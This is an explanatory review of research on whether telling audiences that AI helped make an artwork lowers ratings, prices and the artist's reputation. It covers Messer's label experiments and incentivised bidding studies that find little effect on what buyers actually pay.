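# Does disclosing that an artwork was co-created with AI lower its valuation and the human artist's standing?

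## What is disclosed and how value and standing are measured

Generative AI systems produce pictures, text or sound from a user's instructions. An artwork is co-created when a human artist makes it but leaves part of the job to such a system. Disclosure means telling the audience that AI was involved, and the disclosure penalty is the fall in ratings, payment or reputation that disclosure alone causes. Experiments have repeatedly found that people rate art lower when they believe it came from a machine, but researchers disagree about how large the penalty is for co-created art and whether it affects the artist's reputation and income.

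Disclosure matters because viewers are poor at telling whether a picture was made by AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. The median respondent got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. As Chen and colleagues point out, art outside the laboratory rarely comes with a trustworthy label, so viewers depend heavily on what artists, sellers and platforms choose to disclose.

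### How much of the work the AI does

"Made with AI" covers very different ways of working. In *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, Messer (2024) separates ideation (finding the idea) from implementation (working out the composition or producing the work). One of the fictional painters in Messer's experiments uses AI only for ideation, brainstorming with a chatbot and settling on one idea ("Walking on Sunshine") before designing the picture and painting it in oil. Another thinks of the idea unaided, takes several compositions from an image generator, combines them and paints the result in oil. The difference between the two processes may not be visible in the finished paintings.

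An artist who prompts an off-the-shelf generator hands over more of the work to the software, typing a description and getting back a finished image. Developing the prompt can take a minute or several years. The auction house Christie's has offered a work whose maker first wrote the prompt in 2019 and has rebuilt it for each new generation of AI models since.

Other artists train a model on their own pictures. *Designing Attribution* (Starostka, Vitasovic and colleagues, 2026) lists Anna Ridler's video *Mosaic Virus* (2018), for which Ridler took the training photographs herself. The model was a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones.

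Full generation is the most extensive use of AI. Christie's describes DeepBlack, a 2019 project, as the first "end-to-end AI artist" on the Ethereum blockchain. People are usually still involved, even in this kind of work. Keke, which Christie's presents as an autonomous AI artist, generated a huge number of images and narrowed them to 12,000, but a human artist then guided the cut to 1,200.

### Forms of disclosure

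The simplest form of disclosure is a label with no further detail. In the experiments in *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) labelled each image either "human-created" or "AI-created", with no option for co-created work.

An auction catalogue can disclose the use of AI in its "medium" line, where a reader expects something like "oil on canvas". Christie's listed *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the Paris collective Obvious made in 2018, as "generative Adversarial Network print, on canvas", and Sotheby's listed *La Baronne de Belamy*, from the same series, as "GANS algorithms Inkjet print on canvas". A medium line can also be accurate and leave the AI out. Christie's sold Keke's *Golden Breath* as a digital image paired with a hand-made painting and gave the media as "JPEG" and "acrylic and oil on linen". The entry mentions the AI lower down, under "Further details".

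An artist's statement has room to describe the process and the reasons behind it. Messer's participants read short first-person accounts of this type. The painter who worked without AI began, "In the beginning I delved into myself to find a first idea." The other painters named the software they had used and the stage at which they used it.

Platforms attach labels such as "Made with AI". In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) review earlier research on labels and warnings, mostly outside art. A label's wording, placement and appearance change how people interpret it. When only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the items without one more believable. If AI labels have a similar effect on art, labeling one artist's picture could help the unlabeled picture next to it, whether or not that picture was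 also made with AI.

In practice, artists disclose only some details of how they used AI. Starostka and colleagues studied the labels, statements and websites for 23 AI-related artworks and discussed 13 of them in detail. Artists often named the type of model but rarely explained it, and they described their training data mainly when it was central to the idea of the work. A few deliberately withheld almost everything. The researchers chose the works for variety, and most predate current image generators, so the study shows the range of disclosure practices but not how common each one is.

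### What "value" and "standing" refer to

Studies use the word "value" for at least five different outcomes:

- **Liking** is a rating of how much a person enjoys the work. Bellaiche and colleagues asked "How much do you like this image?" on a five-point scale.
- **Judged worth** is an opinion about what the work would be worth, to anyone. Some studies use a scale; others, such as Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, also ask for an estimate of its monetary value.
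- **Stated willingness to pay** is the most a person says they would give for the work, with nothing at stake.
- **Incentivised bids** also measure willingness to pay, but under rules that can oblige the person to hand over real money.
- **Sale prices** are what buyers paid in a real market.

Researchers do not always distinguish between what people think an artwork is worth and what they would spend on it, though a person can think a painting is worth a great deal and not want to buy it. Bellaiche and colleagues describe their money question as how much participants would hypothetically spend, but it asked, "How much money would this work be worth?"

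People also tend to overstate what they would pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies that had measured both stated and real willingness to pay for the same product, and found that people overstated by about 21% on average. The gap was wider for expensive products and for specialty goods, and much art is both. If people overstate by the same percentage with and without a disclosure, the percentage penalty stays the same. But respondents who don't have to pay can easily name a low price to show disapproval of AI, and if they do, the stated penalty will be larger than the real one.

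Measures of standing, meaning how people regard the artist, include admiration, trust and credit. Messer measured admiration by asking participants how much admiration, respect and appreciation they felt for the painter. Trust is whether people believe in the artist's honesty and motives. Messer's nearest questions concern the artist's passion and commitment, which is closer to sincerity than to trust. Bellaiche and colleagues cite a direct test of trust from outside art, in which readers trusted the sender of an email less after learning that AI had helped to draft it. Credit is the share of the creative work that people assign to the human.

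Creative authenticity is the sense that a work truly expresses its maker's own vision. Messer measured it by asking, for example, whether the painting was "an honest work" and an expression of the artist's personality. It falls between measures of the work's value and measures of the artist's standing, because it is a judgement about the picture that depends almost entirely on beliefs about the artist.

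### How a label experiment works

In a label experiment, researchers show people the same work and randomly assign which statement about its origin each person reads. This isolates the effect of disclosure, which is hard to do by comparing AI art with other art because the works themselves differ.

In a hypothetical experiment, two hundred people look at the same landscape. About half, chosen by coin toss, read a note saying that the artist painted it alone. The rest read that the artist took the composition from an image generator. The first group rates the painting 7 out of 10 on average, and the second rates it 6. Because the groups were formed by chance, they should contain much the same mix of tastes. The note is therefore the likely cause of the one-point gap, provided the gap is larger than chance differences between the groups would produce.

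Whether one point is a lot depends on how widely people's ratings scatter. Cohen's *d*, the usual standardised difference, divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of that scatter:

*d* = (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5, if the standard deviation is 2.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the first group rate the picture above the second group's average, compared with 50% if the note made no difference. *d* is not measured in units of money, so a *d* of 0.5 on a question about money could correspond to a difference of ten dollars or ten thousand.

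Studies also calculate *d* in different ways. When each person rates works under both labels, some researchers divide the mean difference by the spread of the ratings, and others divide it by the spread of the within-person differences, which usually gives a larger number. Bellaiche and colleagues report 0.61 for judged worth, but the same result would be about 0.82 by the method that Horton and colleagues appear to have used in their first experiment. Small differences in *d* between papers therefore deserve little attention.

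The measured effect of an AI label depends on what it is compared with. In the first experiment by Horton and colleagues, 119 people each rated 28 images, half labelled AI-made and half human-made, and the AI label lowered every rating, including how colourful the images seemed. The second experiment removed this side-by-side contrast by splitting 415 people into groups that saw only AI labels, saw no labels, or were told that some unspecified images came from AI. The AI-labelled images still seemed less skilful and less expensive than the unlabelled ones, but the gaps in colourfulness and complexity disappeared. In a third experiment, 405 people rated two paintings. The second painting, labelled human-made, scored higher when the first was labelled AI-made than when both were labelled human-made. Part of the gap between AI-labelled and human-labelled work can therefore come from the contrast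 raising ratings of the human-labelled work. For an artist deciding whether to disclose, the relevant comparison is between disclosing and saying nothing.

Participants in label experiments can also often guess what a conspicuous label is for, and may answer accordingly. Mitrevska and colleagues tried to get around this by recording brain activity and eye movements while 30 people looked at faces. Participants gave labelled faces more but shorter glances than unlabelled ones, which suggests that labels affect how people look at images as well as how they answer questions, though the sample was small and the pictures were not art. Most label experiments also use only one kind of image. All 30 pictures in the first study by Bellaiche and colleagues came from Artbreeder, an AI image website, so the study could measure the effect of the label, which is the relevant effect for disclosure, but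 not the effect of the true source.

### Why the measures can part ways

In that first study, with 149 participants in the analysis, the "AI-created" label lowered liking by a *d* of 0.17, beauty by 0.22, profundity by 0.47 and judged worth by 0.61. Horton and colleagues' first experiment also found a smaller drop in liking (0.25) than in how expensive the images seemed (0.57). A likely reason is that liking depends mainly on what people see, which the label does not change, while judgments of worth also reflect beliefs about effort, skill and what other people would pay.

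Judgements of the artist can also change separately from judgements of the work. In one of Messer's experiments, brainstorming with a chatbot made people admire the painter less but did not, on average, make them like the painting less. Horton and colleagues found that credit also depends on context, with people giving the human in a human–AI collaboration more of the creative credit when they compared the work with art by AI alone.

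Sale prices can also differ from ratings. A rating study averages the responses of everyone asked, including people who would never buy art, while two determined bidders are enough to produce a high price at auction. Disclosing AI use could therefore lower most people's ratings of a work without affecting its price. The price could also collapse because a few collectors lost interest, even if public opinion stayed the same.

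### What art prices depend on besides the image

Art Basel (2026) put global art sales through dealers and public auctions at $59.6 billion in 2025. Buyers in this market pay for the artist's name, scarcity and provenance (the record of who has owned the work and where it came from), as well as for the image. Because anyone can copy a digital file, sellers of AI art create scarcity by limiting the number of works. The Belamy portraits belong to a series of eleven unique images, and DeepBlack's makers capped the collection at 3,073 pieces.

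Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 in October 2018, against an estimate of $10,000, and bills it as the first AI-generated artwork sold at auction. The buyer was paying for that novelty as well as for the image, and there is no identical portrait made without AI to compare it with. Because of this selection problem, in which works sold as AI art differ from other works in more than the use of AI, their prices do not directly show whether disclosure lowers value. Experiments can avoid the problem, but they usually leave out the name, provenance and scarcity that a collector would pay for.

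It also matters who receives the money. On a first sale, the artist shares the price with the gallery. According to Artlogic, a software company serving galleries, the commonly cited split is roughly half each. On a resale, the money goes to the owner. The seller of *La Baronne de Belamy* at Sotheby's was a collector who had bought it from Obvious, so the hammer price went to the collector.

Shaw (2026), in *UK artist resale right at 20*, counts 90 countries that give artists some form of right to a small royalty on resales, but the two largest art markets, the United States and China, are not among them. Under the UK rules, the rate starts at 4% of the price and falls in steps for more expensive works, and the royalty is capped at £12,500 (UK government guidance, *Artist's Resale Right*, 2024). If a work sells for £20,000, the artist would receive about £10,000 on a first sale through a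 gallery with an even split, and £800 on a resale.

First-sale and resale prices can diverge. Prices for the sculptor Carol Bove's new works rose steeply while resale prices lagged, according to the Center for Art Law (2024). If disclosure lowered resale prices, collectors would bear most of the loss. The artist's income would suffer mainly if weak resales led dealers and buyers to pay less for new work.

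## The case that disclosure costs both the artwork and the artist

Disclosure usually has to change what people think of the work or the artist before it can affect what the artist earns. On the most pessimistic view, it lowers both the work's value and the artist's standing. The most direct evidence for this view comes from three experiments Messer published in February 2024. Messer kept a human painter in every scenario and varied which parts of the job the painter gave to AI, whereas most experiments on AI labels compare human work with work by AI alone.

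### One painting, four accounts

For Experiment 1, Messer recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 278. They all saw the same landscape, with the same title, date and fictional artist's name, but each read one of four accounts of how the artist made it. In these accounts, either the artist or a chatbot called "Create" supplied the idea, and either the artist or an image generator called "Implema" supplied the composition. Accounts that mentioned an AI tool came with a picture of its interface.

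Participants rated how aesthetically pleasing the picture was (liking) and whether they thought it was art, which Messer calls "artness". Three more questions measured recognition. They asked whether the painting deserved a prize in an annual competition, a reputation in ten years' time for having influenced art, and a place in a time capsule for the next hundred years. Participants also rated their admiration for the artist. The averages were:

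| Who had the idea | Who laid out the composition | Liking (out of 10) | Artness (out of 10) | Recognition (out of 7) | Admiration (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 7.90 | 8.25 | 3.80 | 4.96 |
| AI | Artist | 7.40 | 7.96 | 3.61 | 4.19 |
| Artist | AI | 6.35 | 5.90 | 2.98 | 3.66 |
| AI | AI | 7.01 | 6.66 | 3.33 | 3.60 |

Ratings of the painting fell most when AI laid out the artist's own idea. Compared with the all-human account, liking dropped from 7.90 to 6.35 and admiration from 4.96 to 3.66. Dividing each drop by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups gives:

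*d* for liking = (7.90 − 6.35) / 2.15 ≈ 0.7

*d* for admiration = (4.96 − 3.66) / 1.39 ≈ 0.9

These effects are sizeable. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 82% of the people who read the all-human account admired the artist more than the average reader of the other account did. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations for recognition and 1.1 for artness, so the account of the process had its largest effect on whether people thought the picture was art. Each group had about 70 people, which leaves a margin of error of roughly a third of a standard deviation either way. That margin is small enough to rule out chance as the explanation, but too large to show that the artist suffers more than the painting.

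By contrast, Messer found that using AI for the idea had no significant effect on liking, recognition or artness. That result averages over paintings composed by the artist and by AI, however. An idea from the chatbot went with lower liking when the artist did the composing (7.40 against 7.90) and higher liking when AI did (7.01 against 6.35). Either difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small penalty for paintings whose idea came from a chatbot. Messer's summary that people like co-created art less fits the results for AI compositions but goes too far for AI ideas.

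Admiration fell from 4.96 to 4.19, or about half a standard deviation, when AI supplied only the idea. It was 3.66 when AI supplied only the composition, and barely lower, at 3.60, when AI supplied both.

### What people inferred about the artist

Messer's main explanation is that using AI lowers a painting's creative authenticity. Messer also expected people to see less effort in co-created work, and to give it some credit for novelty. Participants rated all of these, each out of 7:

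| Who had the idea | Who laid out the composition | Creative authenticity | Effort | Novelty of the process | Artist's creativity | Artist's authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 5.53 | 5.18 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 5.26 |
| AI | Artist | 4.08 | 4.61 | 5.16 | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| Artist | AI | 3.52 | 3.68 | 4.97 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| AI | AI | 2.87 | 3.49 | 5.12 | 4.34 | 3.58 |

Creative authenticity was lowest when AI supplied both the idea and the composition. Novelty, by contrast, rose by about two points when the account mentioned any use of AI, and an artist who had used it only to brainstorm got as much credit for novelty as one who had used it throughout.

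The wording of the questions mostly explains how people could rate the AI-using artists as both more creative and less authentic. Participants rated creativity by judging whether the artist was innovative and "ahead of the times", which is easy to believe of someone using a new tool. They rated authenticity by judging the artist's passion, dedication and commitment. They seem to have pictured an up-to-date artist who cared less about painting.

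Messer then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several beliefs. For artists who started with their own idea, liking fell by 1.55 points overall. The loss of authenticity accounted for a fall of about 0.8 points, and the gain in novelty for a rise of about 0.5. (These are double the published coefficients of −0.40 and 0.26, because Messer coded the human and AI compositions as −1 and 1.) Admiration fell by 1.3 points. Lower authenticity accounted for about 0.9 of that fall, and higher creativity offset about 0.2. The figure of 0.9 is based on the assumption that Messer swapped two figures in the text, because the printed figures imply that authenticity mattered less for artists with their own ideas, while the averages in the table imply the opposite.

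The evidence for these mechanisms is weaker than the evidence that the ratings fell. Messer randomly assigned the accounts, but measured beliefs about authenticity and effort in the same questionnaire as the ratings they are supposed to explain. Someone who dislikes the use of AI in art could easily give low marks to everything. The three mechanisms also don't explain why people liked paintings with an AI idea and an AI composition slightly more than paintings with only an AI composition, even though they rated them lower on authenticity and effort and about the same on novelty. That difference could be due to chance.

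If novelty softens the penalty, the penalty could grow. Messer warns artists not to rely on the novelty effect, because it will fade as more of them use generative models. If the mediation figures are taken at face value, an AI composition would then lower liking by about two points instead of one and a half. But people who use these tools every day might become less suspicious of artists who do the same, and a single experiment cannot show which change would be larger.

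### Effort, contact and control

Messer's predictions draw on older research into why people value art. In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues proposed the "effort heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people judge something's quality by how much work it seems to have taken. In one experiment, people rated two paintings. Half heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and thought it was worth more money. Self-described art experts relied on effort about as much as everyone else.

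The heuristic has had a mixed record since then. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues to replicate two of the original experiments. The result for paintings held up, but a similar experiment with a poem failed the first time and gave mixed results the second.

Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that people took effort as a sign of quality when they were thinking that good art takes effort, but not when they were thinking that it takes talent. This may be why a painter who works fast can still be admired as gifted, while one who works fast because software did the composing gets credit for neither effort nor talent.

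A second line of research concerns the artist's connection to the object. Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, asked why people value an original more than an identical copy. Their five experiments, all using hypothetical scenarios, supported two explanations, that the original is a unique creative act and that the artist had physical contact with it. The first can explain Messer's results, since the software did part of the creative work, but the second cannot, because the artist painted the canvas by hand in all four accounts. An artist who sells a digital image straight from a generator would presumably be penalized for both reasons, so Messer's experiment may understate the penalty for such work.

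In a 2026 review of the explanations, Chen and colleagues add that people attribute more experience and agency to humans than to machines. This may matter less for co-created art, which still has a human to credit.

The closest precedent for Messer's theory is research on creative control, the extent to which one person or group takes responsibility for every stage of making something. In *What wins awards is not always what I buy*, Valsesia, Nunes and Ordanini (2016) found that songs made with greater creative control were more likely to win acclaim. In a later study, they found that creative authenticity explained the effect of control on recognition. Messer borrowed their questions about authenticity and recognition. An artist who lets an image generator lay out a picture gives up some control, so the theory predicts less authenticity and less recognition, which is what Messer found.

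But Valsesia and colleagues also found that control did not affect how much people liked a product or whether they bought it. Bocconi University, where Ordanini works, gives the example of Beck's *Morning Phase*, which won the 2015 Grammy for album of the year. Beck made the album largely on his own, and in a year it sold two-thirds as many copies as Beyoncé's competing album had sold on its first day. If co-created art follows the same pattern, artists who disclose AI use should win fewer prizes and less critical respect but lose few sales.

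Messer's participants did like the painting less, which seems to conflict with this, but the last study by Valsesia and colleagues may reconcile the two. In that study, recognition and liking moved together when the product was unfamiliar and people did not trust their own judgement of it. A landscape by an unknown painter, seen once on a screen, fits that description well. A collector who has followed an artist for years probably relies less on the story of how a picture was made, although Messer did not test this.

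### Art and stock images

In Experiment 3, Messer tested whether the penalty depends on the artist's goal. The 159 people whose answers Messer analysed saw a collection of paintings. Some read that the artist wanted to convey inner feelings, and others that the artist planned to sell the pictures for profit on stock-image platforms. Within each group, some read that the artist controlled the whole process, and others that generative AI had assisted at various stages. Messer had made all the pictures with the AI image generator Adobe Firefly, including those described as entirely human.

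| Stated purpose | Stated maker | Recognition (out of 7) | Liking (out of 10) | Artness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Artist alone | 4.09 | 7.46 | 8.85 |
| Art | Artist with AI | 2.83 | 5.83 | 5.79 |
| Stock images | Artist alone | 2.97 | 6.88 | 7.69 |
| Stock images | Artist with AI | 2.82 | 6.23 | 6.10 |

For work meant as art, AI assistance lowered the recognition people thought it deserved from 4.09 to 2.83 (*d* of about 0.9). For stock images, the drop was only from 2.97 to 2.82 (*d* of about 0.1). People thought the pictures meant as art deserved more recognition than the stock images only when AI had no part in making them.

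This is good evidence that people's expectations of art cause much of the penalty, but it is less reassuring for commercial illustrators than Messer suggests. The recognition questions are about prizes and influence on art, and few people would expect stock images to earn either, with or without AI. Someone choosing a picture for a brochure probably cares more about liking it. AI assistance also lowered the stock images' ratings on the other two measures, artness by 1.6 points and liking by 0.65. Liking fell further for work meant as art, by 1.63, but the difference between the two drops in liking was not statistically significant.

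The experiment also gives better evidence on effort than Experiment 1 did. When the artist meant to make art, the indirect effects on recognition were losses of about 1.2 points through lower authenticity and about 0.7 through lower perceived effort. Both losses were smaller for stock images.

Messer also examined why authenticity fell. AI assistance made people doubt the artist's motives and think the artist had less control over the result, but the effect through perceived control was about three times as strong. On a ten-point scale, participants' estimates of the artist's share of control fell from the equivalent of about 93% to about 53%. Such a large drop, even though the AI was described as an assistant, suggests that people assume the software did a great deal unless they hear otherwise. Messer's Experiment 2 tested whether artists can limit the damage by explaining their part in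 the process.

### How far the results reach

The claim about the artist's standing rests on Experiment 1 alone, because Messer did not measure admiration in the other two. It therefore depends on one landscape from a stock-image site and one fictional painter. Messer's results don't show whether an artist with an established reputation would lose less, because people already have other reasons to admire the work, or more, because fans feel let down.

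The comparison in Experiment 1 also favored the painter who worked without AI. That painter said the idea came from looking inward and the composition from imagination, and participants then rated whether the painting expressed what the artist really thinks and feels. Part of the gap may come from that account rather than from the mention of AI. Gallery visitors who aren't told about AI use usually aren't given such an account either, so the loss from disclosing AI use instead of staying silent could be smaller than the loss Messer measured.

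Messer's disclosure was also hard to miss. Participants read about the tool, saw a picture of its interface, and answered two questions about whether the artist had used "Create" and "Implema" before they rated anything. A line on a wall label would draw much less attention. The prominence of the disclosure may partly explain why liking fell about four times as much, in standardised terms, as it did when Bellaiche and colleagues labelled images as AI-made.

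The participants were ordinary internet users, about 31 years old on average, and those in Experiment 1 had a middling interest in art (3.4 out of 7). Messer got nearly the same results after controlling for interest in art, so differences in interest between the groups did not produce the penalty. Keen art lovers may still react to AI differently from everyone else, but testing that would require comparing the size of the penalty at different levels of interest. Messer recommends further studies with people who know more about art, such as art students.

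Messer's paper is also limited by its age, since the journal received it in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The underlying preference for human-made art seems to have lasted, though. *Struggle Premium* (2026) describes it as persistent even when AI work is of comparable aesthetic quality. It also notes that earlier research mostly compared human and AI creativity in broad terms, without working out which signs of effort matter most to people. This gap matters for co-created art because the artist has usually put in some effort and has to decide how to show it.

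Messer's experiments measured opinions of the work and of the artist. Messer did not ask anyone to pay for a painting or say what it was worth, so the experiments contain no information about prices or income.

### From ratings to livelihoods

Later writers have drawn conclusions about money from Messer's results anyway. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Traditional Art Forms* (Marella, Erukude and Veluru, 2025), a review of the benefits and harms of AI in the arts, includes a passage on the declining value of skill. It says that audiences may devalue a work and its human author when they learn that AI helped to make it, and cites "a recent study on visual art" to the same effect. It then claims that collectors' "unwillingness to pay excessively high prices" for work with less human input disrupts the art market and artists' livelihoods.

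Marella and colleagues cite Messer's article (reference 10) for both the statement about audiences and the statement about the recent study. They cite nothing for the statement about collectors and livelihoods. A reader could easily take these statements for separate pieces of evidence. Marella and colleagues also cite reference 10 for a 2025 study of how listeners respond to AI-generated music, which must be a mistake, since Messer studied only visual art and published in 2024.

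The conclusion could still be true. Kruger and colleagues found that people put a higher price on paintings they believed had taken longer to make, so beliefs about effort can affect judged worth as well as liking. But inferring a loss of income from Messer's ratings requires assuming that people who rate a painting lower would also pay less for it, that collectors would react like Prolific participants, and that the penalty would remain when buyers considered everything else they knew about the artist. Valsesia and colleagues found that creative control affected acclaim but not sales, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption in particular.

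Income also depends on how much an artist produces. In the same review, Marella and colleagues describe a 2024 study of an online art platform in which artists who adopted AI produced about 25% more work and received more "likes". That study does not refute Messer, because nobody randomly assigned what viewers knew about the use of AI, but it shows why a lower price need not mean a lower income. Suppose an artist sells eight paintings a year at £2,000 each, and disclosing the use of AI cuts the price by a fifth, to £1,600. If AI also allows the artist to finish ten paintings in the same time, and all ten sell, the income is £16,000 either way. If the two extra paintings don't sell, income falls to £12,800.

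## The case that buyers pay the same whatever they say

That example assumed that disclosure would cut the artist's price by a fifth. Some researchers, most of them economists, doubt that it would cut the price at all. They accept that people rate art lower when they think AI made it, an effect that Chen and colleagues document with evidence ranging from brain recordings to an art fair. But giving a rating is free, and these researchers think the penalty shrinks or disappears when people have to spend money.

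Two findings described earlier support this case. People overstate what they would pay when nothing is at stake, and Valsesia and colleagues found that creative control affected acclaim but not sales. People can use a stated price to protest against AI, but someone who might have to pay £5 also has to decide whether they want the picture.

### How to get an honest bid

In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, people have a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them. The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, removes that reason. Everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

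Suppose four people bid for a print, and each bids exactly what it is worth to them:

| Bidder | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | £9 | Wins, pays £6 |
| Ben | £6 | Pays nothing |
| Carla | £4 | Pays nothing |
| Dev | £2 | Pays nothing |

Ana gets a print worth £9 to her for £6, a gain of £3. If she had bid £7, she would still have paid £6, because the price is Ben's bid, and at £5 she would have lost the print. Ben could have won by bidding £10, but he would then have paid £9, Ana's bid, for a print worth £6 to him.

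In general, if the print is worth *v* to a bidder and the highest rival bid is *m*:

gain = *v* − *m* if the bidder wins, and 0 otherwise

The bidder can't control *m*, so they do best if they win whenever *v* is larger than *m* and lose whenever it is smaller. Bidding exactly *v* achieves this whatever the others do.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, proposed in 1964, replaces the rivals with a random price. People state the most they would pay, the researcher draws a price, and anyone whose maximum is high enough buys at that price. For the same reason as before, people do best by stating their true value.

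### One story, two authors

The best-known evidence for this view is about text. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) recruited 654 people in the United States in December 2024. Everyone first read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, and was told that the story they were about to read was representative of Brown's writing. Half were told nothing more, so they were left to assume that Brown had written it, while the other half were told that ChatGPT had written it. All of them then read the same story, written by GPT-4, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI.

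The story broke off partway through. Participants stated the most they would give to read the ending, in money (up to 50 cents of their bonus) and in work (up to six minutes of copying out text). A randomly drawn amount of money or work then determined who could read on. The amount drawn was one minute of copying, so nobody paid money, but participants did not know that when they answered.

The AI label lowered an index of seven quality ratings by 0.28 standard deviations but had almost no effect on what people offered. Offers differed by 0.2 cents (about 1%) and 0.04 minutes of work (about 2%), and chance could easily explain both differences. People also spent nearly as long reading the story when they thought ChatGPT had written it.

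Abel and Johnson then asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if the other author had written the story. About 62% said no, and 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. Porter gives the second figure as 40% in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, an article for Bowdoin College, where both researchers work. Most of those who said they would pay more thought human writing was more meaningful, and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. In this group, participants who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but offered about as much to finish it.

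The contrast between words and money is less stark than it looks, because ratings did predict payment in this experiment. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. If the label's effect on ratings had carried over to money at that rate, offers would have fallen by:

0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents

That is about 7% of the average offer of roughly 18 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out a fall of more than 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 2 to 3 cents. Their data therefore rule out a large fall in offers, but are compatible with the modest one we would expect from the ratings.

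Buying a short story also differs from buying a picture. Participants were halfway through a story and paying to find out what happened next, which they may have wanted to know whoever wrote it. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that the result may not apply to the decision to start reading. A buyer has usually seen all of a picture before paying to own it, so beliefs about its maker could matter more.

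### Auctions of prints and mugs

Lane, Pickard and Walker, of Newcastle University, ran the most direct test with pictures, a laboratory experiment with student bidders. They registered it in advance as *Valuing AI Art* (2024) and planned to finish by the end of that November. They planned to gather 100 public-domain images by human artists and 100 from the image generator Midjourney, and to keep only those whose origin people could not guess in an online survey. From these they would choose ten of each kind, matched on what other people said they would pay without knowing the source.

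Bidders would then compete in groups of four in ten second-price auctions for A5 prints. Only one auction, chosen at random afterwards, would count, so nobody would have to spread their money across ten lots. The researchers would explain why the best strategy is to bid what a print is worth to them, and would give everyone a practice round with feedback.

The plan had four groups of 60 people. Two groups bid on AI prints and two on human-made ones, and only one group in each pair learned the source. This design can separate a penalty for AI work, where disclosure lowers bids for the AI prints, from a premium for human work, where it raises bids for the human prints. Lane and colleagues predicted both effects.

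*No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, a 2025 working paper, found no meaningful discount or premium. The "silver lining" is presumably the hope that human artists could charge extra for being human.

In 2026 the three researchers joined Timo Heinrich of Hamburg University of Technology for a larger study. Their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich and colleagues, 2026), was to recruit 1,068 people between 8 June and 17 July from a general-population online panel instead of a student pool. Each person would have £12 to bid in ten auctions, again in groups of four. Half would bid on prints and half on mugs printed with a haiku. According to the plan, the human-made images came from art students, Newcastle University's library archives and a museum in Bremen, and the human-written haiku came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books.

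The researchers again predicted lower bids for AI work, for both prints and mugs, despite their laboratory result. Hamburg University of Technology announced the resulting working paper, *A Silver Lining?* (2026), on 23 July, but the announcement gives no results. The researchers phrased their old conclusion as a question in the new title, which could mean that the first finding was not replicated, that the results differed between prints and mugs, or only that they had become more cautious. The laboratory result is therefore provisional, and anyone relying on it should check it against the larger study.

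The larger study also cannot measure what an artist would gain by saying nothing, because all of its bidders know the source. It can only compare "made by AI" with "made by a human". The AI and human prints show different images, and although the researchers matched them on appeal, any remaining difference in quality would affect the comparison.

### Computer games with and without a human designer

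The experiments so far compare human work with work by AI alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested something closer to co-creation, using computer games. In July and August 2026, they had ordinary people and creative professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, redesign simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI wrote its own instructions. Under the random-price rule, buyers could offer up to $1 to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the original.

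In the full experiment of 1,025 people, buyers who didn't know who designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones. If people value human involvement, this gap should shrink when they know the designer. With labels identifying the designer, the gap was 6.0 cents, a change well within the margin of error. Buyers had noticed the labels, which they correctly recalled for 93% of the games.

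Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether buyers pay more out of concern for the maker's livelihood, a reason many of Abel and Johnson's participants gave. They told some buyers that the human designer would receive whatever they offered, and others that their offer would not affect the designer's pay. The two groups placed about the same value on human games relative to AI games. Lane and colleagues' first experiment could not have detected this motive, because its human images were in the public domain and no artist stood to gain.

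The test is weaker than it first appears. Judging by the published figures, the experiment could have missed a shift of 6 or 7 cents towards human-designed games, and the average human-designed game fetched only 37 cents in the first of its three studies. Every game also involved AI, so buyers could not pay more for one made without it. An artist who discloses AI use is usually competing with others who say they use none, and some buyers may want art made without AI even if they care little about how much of the work a human did.

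### Ratings and bids for the same pictures

A study from Singapore offers further evidence that people's ratings of art poorly predict what they will pay for it. In *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned human artists to make commercial logos, watercolour landscapes and charcoal drawings of animals, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make new versions. According to *X Intelligence Issue 9* (2025), a magazine from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, 155 people rated the pictures for creativity in online laboratory sessions and bid real money for their favourites.

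They consistently rated the AI versions as more creative, but bid more for them in only one of the three kinds of picture, the landscapes. Prisse describes no labels or statements about who made each picture, so the experiment measures how appealing the pictures were and doesn't test the effect of disclosure. The derived pictures resemble co-created work in one respect, since each began with a human drawing.

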